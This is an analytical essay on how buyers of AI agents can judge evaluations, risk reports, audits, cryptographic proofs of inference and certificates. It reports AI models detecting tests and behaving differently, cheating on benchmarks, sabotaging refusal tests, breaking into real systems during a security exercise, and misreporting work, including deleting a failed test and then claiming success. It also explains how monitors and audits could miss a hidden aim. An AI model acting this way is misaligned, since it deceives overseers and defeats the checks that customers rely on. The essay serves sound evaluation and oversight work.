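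The share of audit transcripts with such a score was 32% for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) gives these figures and argues that Anthropic's published results show almost nothing about the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Anthropic's wording is also, in cheema's view, too confusing to establish how common the awareness was.

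The complaint about behaviour is serious because 43% is not the share of transcripts in which the model hid something. The model may have refused a dubious request more firmly than usual, or less firmly. In its readings of Mythos 5.1's internals, Anthropic found cases in which the model knowingly failed a refusal test because it thought the environment was fake. In Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the internals could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on behaviour so far. A buyer can conclude from the 43% that the audit may often fail to represent ordinary use, but not whether the model behaves better or worse in ordinary use.

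A small experiment published in the same week, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), measured whether a model misbehaves more or less when told it is being tested. It used Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with tighter safeguards. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence reduced the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

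If the bank counted every run without the shortcut as a pass, one sentence would have raised Fable 5.2's pass rate from 66% to 93% without any change to the model. The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Cheating on a task is also different from scheming. Still, the wider results should worry anyone who ranks models by such scores. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on peralice's own honeypots and Opus 5.5 about 30%, which made Fable look more honest. But Fable also cheated in another benchmark's task, where nobody had planted the flaws as bait.

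OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use. Telling the models that the task was a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it tested had a large effect, and the correct objective and an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions.

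These findings may be compatible with peralice's, because the sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour included what the benchmark measured as well as the fact that it was a benchmark. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* reports a similar pattern in Google DeepMind's work on its Gemini models. Gemini took more unethical actions in artificial scenarios when it interpreted them as a puzzle or a capability test. A model may therefore fail a safety test that it mistakes for a puzzle but behave well at the bank, or pass one that it recognises and behave worse there.

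A single "awareness rate" is a poor basis for correcting test scores. Suppose a developer tells a bank that its model passed 95% of its safety tests and recognized half of them as tests. The bank cannot just discount that half, because it does not know what kind of tests the model thought they were or whether recognizing them helped it pass. The bank would have to ask for separate pass rates for cases with and without signs of awareness, and preferably for an experiment that changed the model's beliefs about the test while keeping the task the same.

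### One case can prove misbehaviour, but no number can prove its absence

Passing a test does not prove a developer's claim that its model never does a certain thing. However, one verified case of the model doing it disproves the claim, whether or not the model detected the test.

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a security exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking included in its general releases. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

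This incident alone is enough to show that Mythos 5 was capable of such actions. It does not show how often the model would take them in a bank, where a refund agent rarely has a reason to break into a network. It also does not establish that the model was scheming, since a model may overstep by pursuing its assigned task too aggressively.

Proving that a behaviour is absent is much harder, even when it would leave an obvious trace. Earlier that summer, Anthropic had looked for security tests in which its models broke into real third-party systems. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

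Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is good evidence that few, if any, remain undetected, but it depends on whether the collection was complete this time, whether the first scan flagged every relevant transcript, and whether Claude recognised an incident when it read one.

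Using Claude to check Claude could also be a weakness, if models are lenient towards others from the same developer. Anthropic has tested for this by having models grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour that it attributed either to Claude or to another developer's model. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude, but only by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. A bias that small seems unlikely to hide a break-in.

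Searching transcripts for hidden aims would be harder than searching them for internet connections, because a hidden aim leaves no distinctive mark that a program can filter for. An internet connection leaves an address in the record, so a program can discard 98% of the transcripts before anyone reads them.

In all four incidents the models were wrong about what was real. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the open internet. Most worry about test awareness concerns models that behave well because they recognise a test, but here the false belief that they were being tested may have made real harm more likely. Anthropic has since begun to measure how readily a model does something dangerous after concluding that its surroundings are not real, and Mythos 5.1 acted dangerously in this situation significantly less often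 than Mythos 5.

Partly because of these incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that "low" is still right for the newest model. As we would expect from the table above, a few bad cases helped raise the estimate even though the models had passed a great many tests in the meantime.

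A seller can less easily dismiss misbehaviour as an artefact of testing when it occurs in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions (around 170) and seriously evaded monitoring in about the same share. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported the conversion as complete. Unless reviewers wrongly flagged some sessions, these rates are better treated as minimums, because they include only misbehaviour that a reader of the session could detect.

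### When fewer faults are a bad sign

Cheating can spoil a test even when the test isn't meant to measure honesty. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. For example, it sometimes extracted information about the expected answer instead of working the answer out.

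The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

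METR was nevertheless somewhat reassured, because the model cheated fairly openly and OpenAI had found and reported other incidents in its own use of the model. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these faults, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train the model's written reasoning to look good, since such training could teach a model to leave its intentions out of that reasoning.

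This is awkward for sellers, because if the next model displays far fewer faults, it may be better behaved or it may have learned to hide them. METR wrote that it could become more concerned in that case. Some of the incidents that OpenAI reported already involved attempts to conceal misbehaviour. METR thinks the usual tests before release cannot show which explanation is right, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

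METR's inference also has limits. Suppose a developer catches 90% of clumsy misbehaviour and 10% of careful misbehaviour. If it catches nine clumsy cases, it has probably missed about one more. But it may have missed nine careful cases for every one it caught, and the clumsy cases would be no evidence of them. The inference works best if models learn to hide faults gradually, so that the developer catches some half-hidden cases first.

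A vendor could easily overstate what an evaluation of this kind covers. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol focused on capability because METR considered it the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined whether the model would greatly speed up AI research, and stated in its summary that it did not try to assess alignment properties. A sales brochure could truthfully say "METR evaluated this model before release", but that would give the bank no evidence about hidden aims. The bank should ask what the evaluator was trying to find out.

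A buyer should also ask who approved the text of an evaluation report. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's summary, and OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that rested on confidential information. The review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Scheming or playing to the audience

A model that misbehaves in a test for scheming may not be scheming either. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that some models misbehave because they have picked up what AI safety researchers expect to see. Sycophancy usually means telling users what they want to hear, but here it means pleasing researchers with an interesting failure.

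It is hard to convince a model that a conversation is real. Researchers told models that they were talking to real users, then asked them to classify each conversation as a test or real use. The models still chose "test" 15% to 55% of the time, depending on the model and the style of writing. Text written in the style of an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and citations, raised that rate by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with ordinary writing.

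A scheming model that suspects it is being tested should behave well, whatever its instructions say about real users. But researchers have seen models misbehave under such instructions, so Baek and colleagues conclude that scheming can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers also studied a small open model from OpenAI, using 200 responses that the model believed might be used for training and 200 that it believed were private. They compared internal features associated with pleasing an evaluator to those associated with scheming, such as worry about getting caught. Features related to ratings differed about three times as much between the two conditions as any other group. In another experiment, models trained to be more sycophantic became more sensitive to signs of a test.

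The case is suggestive but not conclusive. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes a schemer always acts on its suspicions, and that a sophisticated one might not trust the signs. A model that labels 15% of conversations as tests also treats the other 85% as real, and a schemer could misbehave in those. Concern about ratings is ambiguous too, because a schemer that wants to pass has reason to think about its rating. Baek and colleagues claim only that current methods cannot separate the two explanations using a model's internals.

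A model that only acts as researchers expect has no lasting aim of its own to pursue at the bank, where there are no researchers. But its test results are still a poor guide to its behaviour there, and the same tendency to meet expectations may lead it to tell customers what they would like to hear about their refunds.

A failed test is also weaker evidence of scheming if models may misbehave because they think researchers are looking for it. In the earlier example, only 1% of models that were not scheming failed. Suppose 20% of them fail for this reason, while a perceptive schemer still fails 5% of the time. A failure would then lower the chance of scheming from 5% to 1.3%, because models that are not scheming fail more often than the schemer. With a clumsy schemer that fails 90% of the time, a failure would raise the chance to 19%, rather than the 83% in the earlier example. The failure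 still proves that the model misbehaved. A tester who wants to know why has to vary the situation, for instance by removing the hints about what researchers are looking for and checking whether the behaviour persists.

### Tests that resemble real work

If a model can recognise a test by its artificial style, the tester can use material from real jobs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the researchers ran the same check on real conversations with the new model and compared the results with their forecast.

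The study covered about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. The new model showed signs of test awareness about as often in the replayed conversations as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. Forecasts of how often it would misbehave were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rate. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed substantially, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven using a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

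For GPT-5.4, the method was only about as accurate overall as assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before, because many rates barely changed. It also badly underestimated a form of cheating that the researchers call calculator hacking. They expected it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering might fix.

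A bank would gain less from these forecasts than a user of ChatGPT. The main study left out traffic from business customers and from software that connects directly to the model, as a vendor's refund agent would. It also examined one reply at a time, but splitting a refund and falsifying the record takes an agent several steps. The researchers aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour occurring in at least about three in 100,000 cases, so a model that acted on a hidden aim once in a million cases would probably go undetected.

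However, the bank could replay its own conversations. When the developer releases a new model, the bank or its vendor could have it handle 10,000 old refund requests in a copy of the bank's systems, then compare the refunds and records with the old ones. Outsiders without access to such conversations can use public collections of chats. OpenAI used five of its models to regenerate replies to roughly 100,000 conversations from one such collection, WildChat. The resulting forecasts of the models' behavior were weaker than those from private data but still informative.

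Replaying real conversations makes a test harder for the model to recognise, but ordinary conversations seldom give a scheming model an opportunity worth taking. Testers therefore still need scenarios with something at stake, which are the most likely to look staged.

### Hiding tests among real jobs

A tester can also exploit the model's uncertainty about whether it is being tested. Ticket inspectors do not need to check every passenger if no passenger knows when they will come. Economists study this with inspection games, and the same reasoning applies to an agent that cannot be sure whether a refund request is real.

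Suppose an agent with a hidden aim gains 1 point whenever it acts on the aim in a real case, and loses 9 points if it does so in a test, because the developer then withdraws it. If a share *t* of cases are tests and the agent can't tell which, acting on the aim gains it (1 − *t*) − 9*t* points on average, which is negative whenever *t* is above 10%. So if slightly more than one in ten of a bank's requests were tests, the agent would have no reason to misbehave in any of them.

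If the agent can often recognize tests, the bank needs many more of them to deter misbehavior. Suppose some feature, such as an unusually tidy complaint, appears in 90% of tests and 10% of real cases. If one case in ten is a test, then only about one in 80 of the cases without that feature is a test, and the agent can profitably misbehave in those. To deter it in those cases, the bank would have to make half of all cases tests. It would probably cost the bank less to make fake complaints as untidy as real ones.

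The stakes matter as much as how well the tests are disguised. An agent that gains 99 from one success and loses only 1 if caught would misbehave unless more than 99% of such opportunities were tests. Hidden tests therefore work well for small refunds, where no single one is worth much and the bank can easily invent more, but badly for rare chances to do something large and irreversible.

Hidden tests could be useful to the bank without establishing that the agent has no hidden aims. An agent that behaves well only because any case might be a test still has its hidden aim, but the bank may not mind as long as the tests continue. The calculation assumes that the agent weighs gains against losses in this way, and that the bank notices whenever the agent fails a test. The bank is more likely to notice a failure with refunds than with advice.

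## What outsiders learn from access inside the developer

A developer has evidence about a model's hidden aims that the bank can't get from a trial. It knows how it trained the model, can examine the model's internals, and has logs of the model working on the developer's own projects. An outsider with access to all this could tell the bank more than the bank could learn from any test score, provided the outsider can interpret the evidence and is free to share the findings.

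### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 tries to argue in detail from evidence of this kind. It is 186 pages long and covers the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its section on misalignment covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2. Anthropic asks whether a model with powerful access inside an organisation could misuse that access in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research.

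Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. A model could do safety research badly on purpose or sabotage particular projects. It could plant flaws in code or training data to help later models. It could copy itself to outside computers or run unnoticed on Anthropic's own. It could also do damage inside another AI developer or a government.

Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds. For each kind the expected harm is, roughly, the chance that the misalignment exists, times the harm it would do, times the chance that nobody stops it:

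| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm it would do | Chance that nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known from observed behaviour | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and present in most situations | Very low | No estimate | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and present only in some situations | Low, combined with the harm | Low, combined with the chance | Low |

In the first row, Anthropic concedes that the models misbehave, but argues that the misbehaviour it has seen is not catastrophic, seems to come from models trying too hard to complete their task, and shows no sign of covert misalignment.

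For the second row, Anthropic offers four arguments. First, it trained earlier, less capable models in similar ways and never saw severe misalignment in them. Second, when it deliberately trained a model to be misaligned in most situations, the results were not subtle, so it expects it would notice an accidental case. It has been less confident of this since a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Third, it considers it highly unlikely that a model would behave well throughout training and badly afterwards. Fourth, it believes that its alignment assessment gives a misaligned model many chances to slip up, and that the model's awareness of being tested does not undermine the result.

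The same arguments are weaker for the third row, because a fault that appears only in some situations is easier to miss. Anthropic therefore adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough.

The last column depends mostly on monitoring. Anthropic reasons that a model trying to cause harm would probably need several attempts, that many of them would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, and that it would catch at least one and respond. If the attempts are independent and monitoring has only a 20% chance of catching each one, it has about a 99% chance of catching at least one of 20. But it has only a 20% chance of catching a model that needs a single attempt, so Anthropic makes a separate argument about irreversible harm.

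### The claim that supports the others

Much of this reasoning treats the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is none. This inference holds only if a model can't misbehave without leaving signs. Anthropic therefore first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on.

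If the claim that the model can't act covertly is wrong, several other claims fail with it. Suppose an analyst accepts that claim and puts the chance of unknown misalignment at 1% and the chance that safeguards miss it at 5%. The product is one in 2,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the model can act covertly, in which case the two figures would be 20% and 80%. The overall chance becomes 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.16, or about 1.6%, which is 33 times as high. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a problem that Butler and Finelli found with backup software. Multiplying small probabilities is safe only if the failures have no common cause.

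Anthropic admits some of the gaps. It says that deliberate underperformance is inherently hard to detect. It does not confidently claim that it could contain a model with unknown misalignment in most situations, and relies instead on such a model being unlikely. The list of eight routes includes only those Anthropic could think of. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK security exercise in which Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations.

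Anthropic says it changed its rating from "very low" to "low" in this report because the cybersecurity incidents made it more uncertain. It had learned that its models could do something serious without its noticing for months, though it had not discovered a hidden aim. Every argument that assumes Anthropic would have seen a problem is therefore less persuasive.

Outsiders had trouble finding out how large the gap was. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, listed questions the company had not fully answered. They included which models and what period its search of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether it could affirm that there were no incidents beyond the three it had found, though there were in fact more.

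The rating also doesn't address the bank's question, because it covers only catastrophic risk. An agent that splits refunds and records false reasons for them could cost the bank a lot of money without making a catastrophe more likely, so a developer could know about this habit and still honestly rate the catastrophic risk as low. The bank should therefore read the evidence on known misbehaviour, which may include something similar, before it looks at the rating.

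### Looking for an aim that someone planted

Researchers can plant a hidden aim in a model to test whether auditors would find it. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, one group trained a model to do whatever its automated graders would reward, including things they rewarded by mistake, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. Four teams that did not know the aim then investigated the model, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies.

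The fourth team was in a similar position to the bank. That team's failure is a good argument for inside access, but four teams and one model are too few to establish a reliable detection rate. Even if each team counted as an independent trial, three successes in four would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

How much a clean audit should reassure a buyer depends on where in that range the auditors fall. Suppose, as before, that the bank starts with a 5% chance that a model is scheming, and that auditors clear 95% of the models that are not scheming. If auditors find three quarters of hidden aims, a clean audit lowers the chance to 1.4%. If they find only a fifth, it lowers the chance to 4.2%, which is hardly worth paying for.

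A planted aim may also be easier to find than one a model picks up by accident. The group that trained the model in the exercise used documents describing the graders' mistakes, and auditors could find those documents by searching the training data. If a model picked up an aim because it happened to earn rewards, nobody would have written documents about it. Auditors would have to infer the aim from thousands of rewarded answers or from the model's internals.

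Examining a model's internals is useful because a model that controls what it writes may not control what it represents. Anthropic's tool for translating activations into sentences has already revealed cases where a model recognised a test without saying so. An aim may be harder to detect because, unlike a thought about the present situation, it is a disposition that may stay inactive for months. Auditors looking for an aim also need to know how often the tool misses one, since finding no sign of it could mean either that the model has none or that the tool translates that part of the model badly.

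Some outside bodies assess alignment without this kind of access. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute had four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, act as a research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory. The institute looked for attempts to sabotage safety research and tested whether the models could tell the simulation from real use. This is closer to the bank's question than a capability test is, but it still only shows how the models behave in a test.

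### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much they take on trust, and a buyer who hears only that "an audit took place" can't tell how much that was. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to make this visible. They range from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous checks that could withstand an attempt to deceive the auditors:

| Level | What the auditor does | Readiness |
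|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assesses a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and examines more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
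| AAL-4 | Rules out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, or an AI system could summarise them.

Suppose the developer claims that it monitors everything its models do inside the company. An auditor at the lowest level might read a description of the monitoring and try it out on examples. At the next level, the auditor might choose which logs to inspect and question the engineers who handle alerts. To rule out deception, the auditor would have to establish that no computers anywhere in the company run the model without monitoring, and a company that wanted to cheat would not disclose them.

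Even AAL-4 addresses only the company's honesty, not the model's. A developer can exaggerate its tests of a model that is in fact harmless, or report them honestly and still sell a scheming model that has deceived it. If an auditor confirms that Anthropic reported all its evidence truthfully, outsiders know as much as Anthropic does, but Anthropic itself relies on the claim that its models can't act covertly.

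The company's honesty still matters a good deal, because outsiders learn some facts only if the company volunteers them. The August report contained several that no test of a model would have uncovered. One, reported by The Next Web, was that Anthropic had run 133 million contractor chats over eleven months without the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points out that the company disclosed much of the alarming material without having to, and finds the report moderately reassuring overall, if Anthropic did not silently leave out the worst.

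A reader can't check that condition. Brundage proposes paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims, for example by revealing that a laboratory deceptively chose which model to show its auditors. Such rewards might make a company less willing to hide what its employees know, since any of them could report it and collect. They would not help to find an aim in the model that nobody at the company knows about.

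### What METR saw and what it could publish

Access has improved since January 2026, when *Frontier AI Auditing* described these levels. METR's work at Anthropic shows by how much:

| METR's work | Access | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Included 10 business days of testing through the ordinary software connection, with five tasks | Does AI dramatically speed up research at Anthropic? |
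| Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and 10 business days of testing with visible reasoning | How capable is the model at AI research? |
| Assessment at Anthropic, August to October | 11 weeks with internal data on models, computing power and staff, and about 15 interviews | How much does AI speed up research at Anthropic? |

METR's work on Opus 5.5 did not cover alignment properties, and it was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied and used its own tests as a supplement. The questionnaire covered "control factors" as well as capabilities, so the information went a little beyond a set of scores.

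The autumn assessment went much deeper. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a small team that reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, employee surveys, and records of computing power. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic has since expanded that access, or at least promised to. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers would get the same level of access to internal systems as employees for safety reviews.

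The assessment seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 in the breadth of its evidence. But it covered only one risk, the speed of AI research, and did not cover hidden aims.

METR came closer to the bank's question when it reviewed Anthropic's arguments about sabotage. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. Such a reviewer can find a weak argument or a missing experiment, but does not independently establish that the model has no hidden aims.

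METR's reviews also draw on material that the public can't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. For that review, METR read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

The August report is an example of what such access can add. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly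 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but the difference in wording mattered because, under its policy, Anthropic would have treated the risk differently at a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect that the judgment was so close.

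### How conclusions weaken on the way to a buyer

METR could freely publish its main conclusions from the autumn assessment, but not all the reasons for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster.

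The redactions make it hard for a reader to disagree with METR. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. An outside expert who might have interpreted it differently can't examine it, so the bank can't get a second opinion. Readers also can't assume the worst about a redacted passage, as buyers would about an unlabelled box of apples in Grossman's model, because an honest developer has trade secrets too. Anthropic redacted even the title of one appendix in the contents list of the February Risk Report.

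As a partial remedy, METR's agreement let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore at least know which conclusions rest on METR's word. The bank should look for a similar right in any audit a vendor sends it, because otherwise it can't tell whether awkward findings were removed from the report.

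Conclusions also lose their qualifications as they pass from experts to busy readers. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. As Lorica notes, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with models from other developers included. The developer may quote the range, the vendor's sales team will probably quote "twice", and the bank's purchasing department may remember only that METR was involved. Similarly, an alignment audit's conclusion that "we found no evidence of hidden aims with methods that might have missed them" could become "independently verified safe".

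The bank can resist this by asking for the auditor's own text and having someone competent read it. A large bank may employ such a person, but a small business would have to rely on the vendor's summary or on a certificate that reduces the audit to a yes or no.

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model and the software around it. It proposes that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

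METR's work on Mythos 5.2 shows how quickly findings can go out of date. In a summary published on November 9, METR (2026) reported observations from September 23 and referred readers to its newer assessment for a broader view. The version it had tested appears in that assessment as "Model 3 Early". METR's summaries on Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten weeks apart. The autumn assessment took 11 weeks, so an audit of that length could begin when one model is released and end after the release of the next.

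The vendor also makes changes. Suppose an auditor examined the refund agent when it could pay out at most $100, and the vendor later raises the limit to $5,000 and lets the agent edit customer records. The underlying model is the same, but it can now gain more by misbehaving and can edit the records to hide it. A useful audit report would therefore list the model version, the vendor's instructions, the tools and the payment limit. The bank could then require the vendor to report changes to any of these, and treat the audit as expired until someone has reviewed the change.

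All this assumes that the auditors examined the model the bank is using. They generally have to trust the developer on this, because an outside evaluator has no way to confirm that the model it tested is the one the developer serves to customers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Customers can't tell either, since a cheaper substitute would also write competent replies.

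### Proving which model answered

Cryptography may solve this last problem. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that can prove that a particular model produced a given reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two steps. The provider first commits to a model by publishing a kind of fingerprint of its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each reply, which can convince the customer that those weights produced the reply without revealing the weights.

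An auditor could record the fingerprint of the model it examined. The proofs would match that fingerprint if the bank's agent used the same model, but not if the developer had given the auditor a specially well-behaved version.

Proving which AI model produced an answer has become much faster, but it still takes a lot of computing time. As late as March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reported that existing proof systems could take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights, and proposed a sampling method that needs less computation. Anthropic tested its proof system, FlashProve, on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one chip can prove about 110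 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, while the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. The new proofs still take 70 to 95 times as much computing time as running the model normally.

Few customers would pay that for every reply, but the bank could ask for proofs of a random sample, chosen after the replies have arrived. If the agent makes 10,000 requests a day and the bank picks one in 1,000, the proofs add 7% to 10% to the computing bill. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and the bank can check it in 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. After 30 days the bank would have 300 proofs. If all are valid, then by the rule of three it can be 95% confident that the provider substituted another model in fewer than 1% of replies.

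Secure hardware is a cheaper alternative. A chip signs a statement identifying the software it is running, but the bank has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider has to be willing to use such chips.

The same technique could prove a test result. Suppose the developer publishes 1,000 test questions, the model's answers and a proof for each answer. Anyone could mark the answers, and the proofs would show that the model with that fingerprint gave them. The developer could no longer invent a score or pass off a better model's score as this model's. It could still run each question ten times and prove only the best answer, unless the testers fixed the model's random choices in advance. It could also test 20 models and publish the proofs only for the one that did best.

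The proofs also would not make the test better at measuring what it is meant to measure. They would not show that the questions were new to the model, that the marking was sensible or that a good score means anything for a bank. If a scheming model recognised the test and behaved well for that reason, the proofs would still be valid, because the model did give those answers.

The bank can't yet buy FlashProve with confidence. Anthropic calls it intermediate progress. The team proved the protocol's main security properties with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but Pogorelec reports that there is no guarantee that the paper, the checked protocol and the working code all match. The fingerprint covers only the model's weights, so a vendor could change the agent's instructions from "refuse doubtful refunds" to "keep customers happy" and still pass every check on which model had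 answered.

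## Certificates and insurance sold with AI agents

A vendor can also get a certificate for the finished agent, including its instructions, tools and payment limits. One is AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Fortune (2025) reported that the start-up launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of Anthropic. AIUC also insures the agents it certifies, so a vendor could offer the bank a tested agent and a promise of payment if it fails.

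### How a vendor earns the certificate

AIUC-1 has six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. "Safety" mostly means preventing harmful or off-topic replies, and "society" means preventing misuse of the agent for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Reliability covers an agent that invents a refund rule, and data and privacy covers one that shows a customer somebody else's complaint.

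The vendor first chooses which agent to certify. AIUC's staff go through the vendor's policies, technical documents and safeguards, list what is missing and help the vendor supply it. They then attack the agent, for example by trying to make it invent facts, leak data or misuse its tools. An audit firm accredited by AIUC examines the rest of the evidence, and AIUC reviews the file and issues the certificate. The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited.

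The auditor returns every year, and AIUC repeats its tests every quarter. If the developer replaces the underlying model a week after a test, the bank could use the new version for about 12 weeks before an outsider tests it. But the standard requires the vendor to run its own tests before a major change and to name someone who approves the change.

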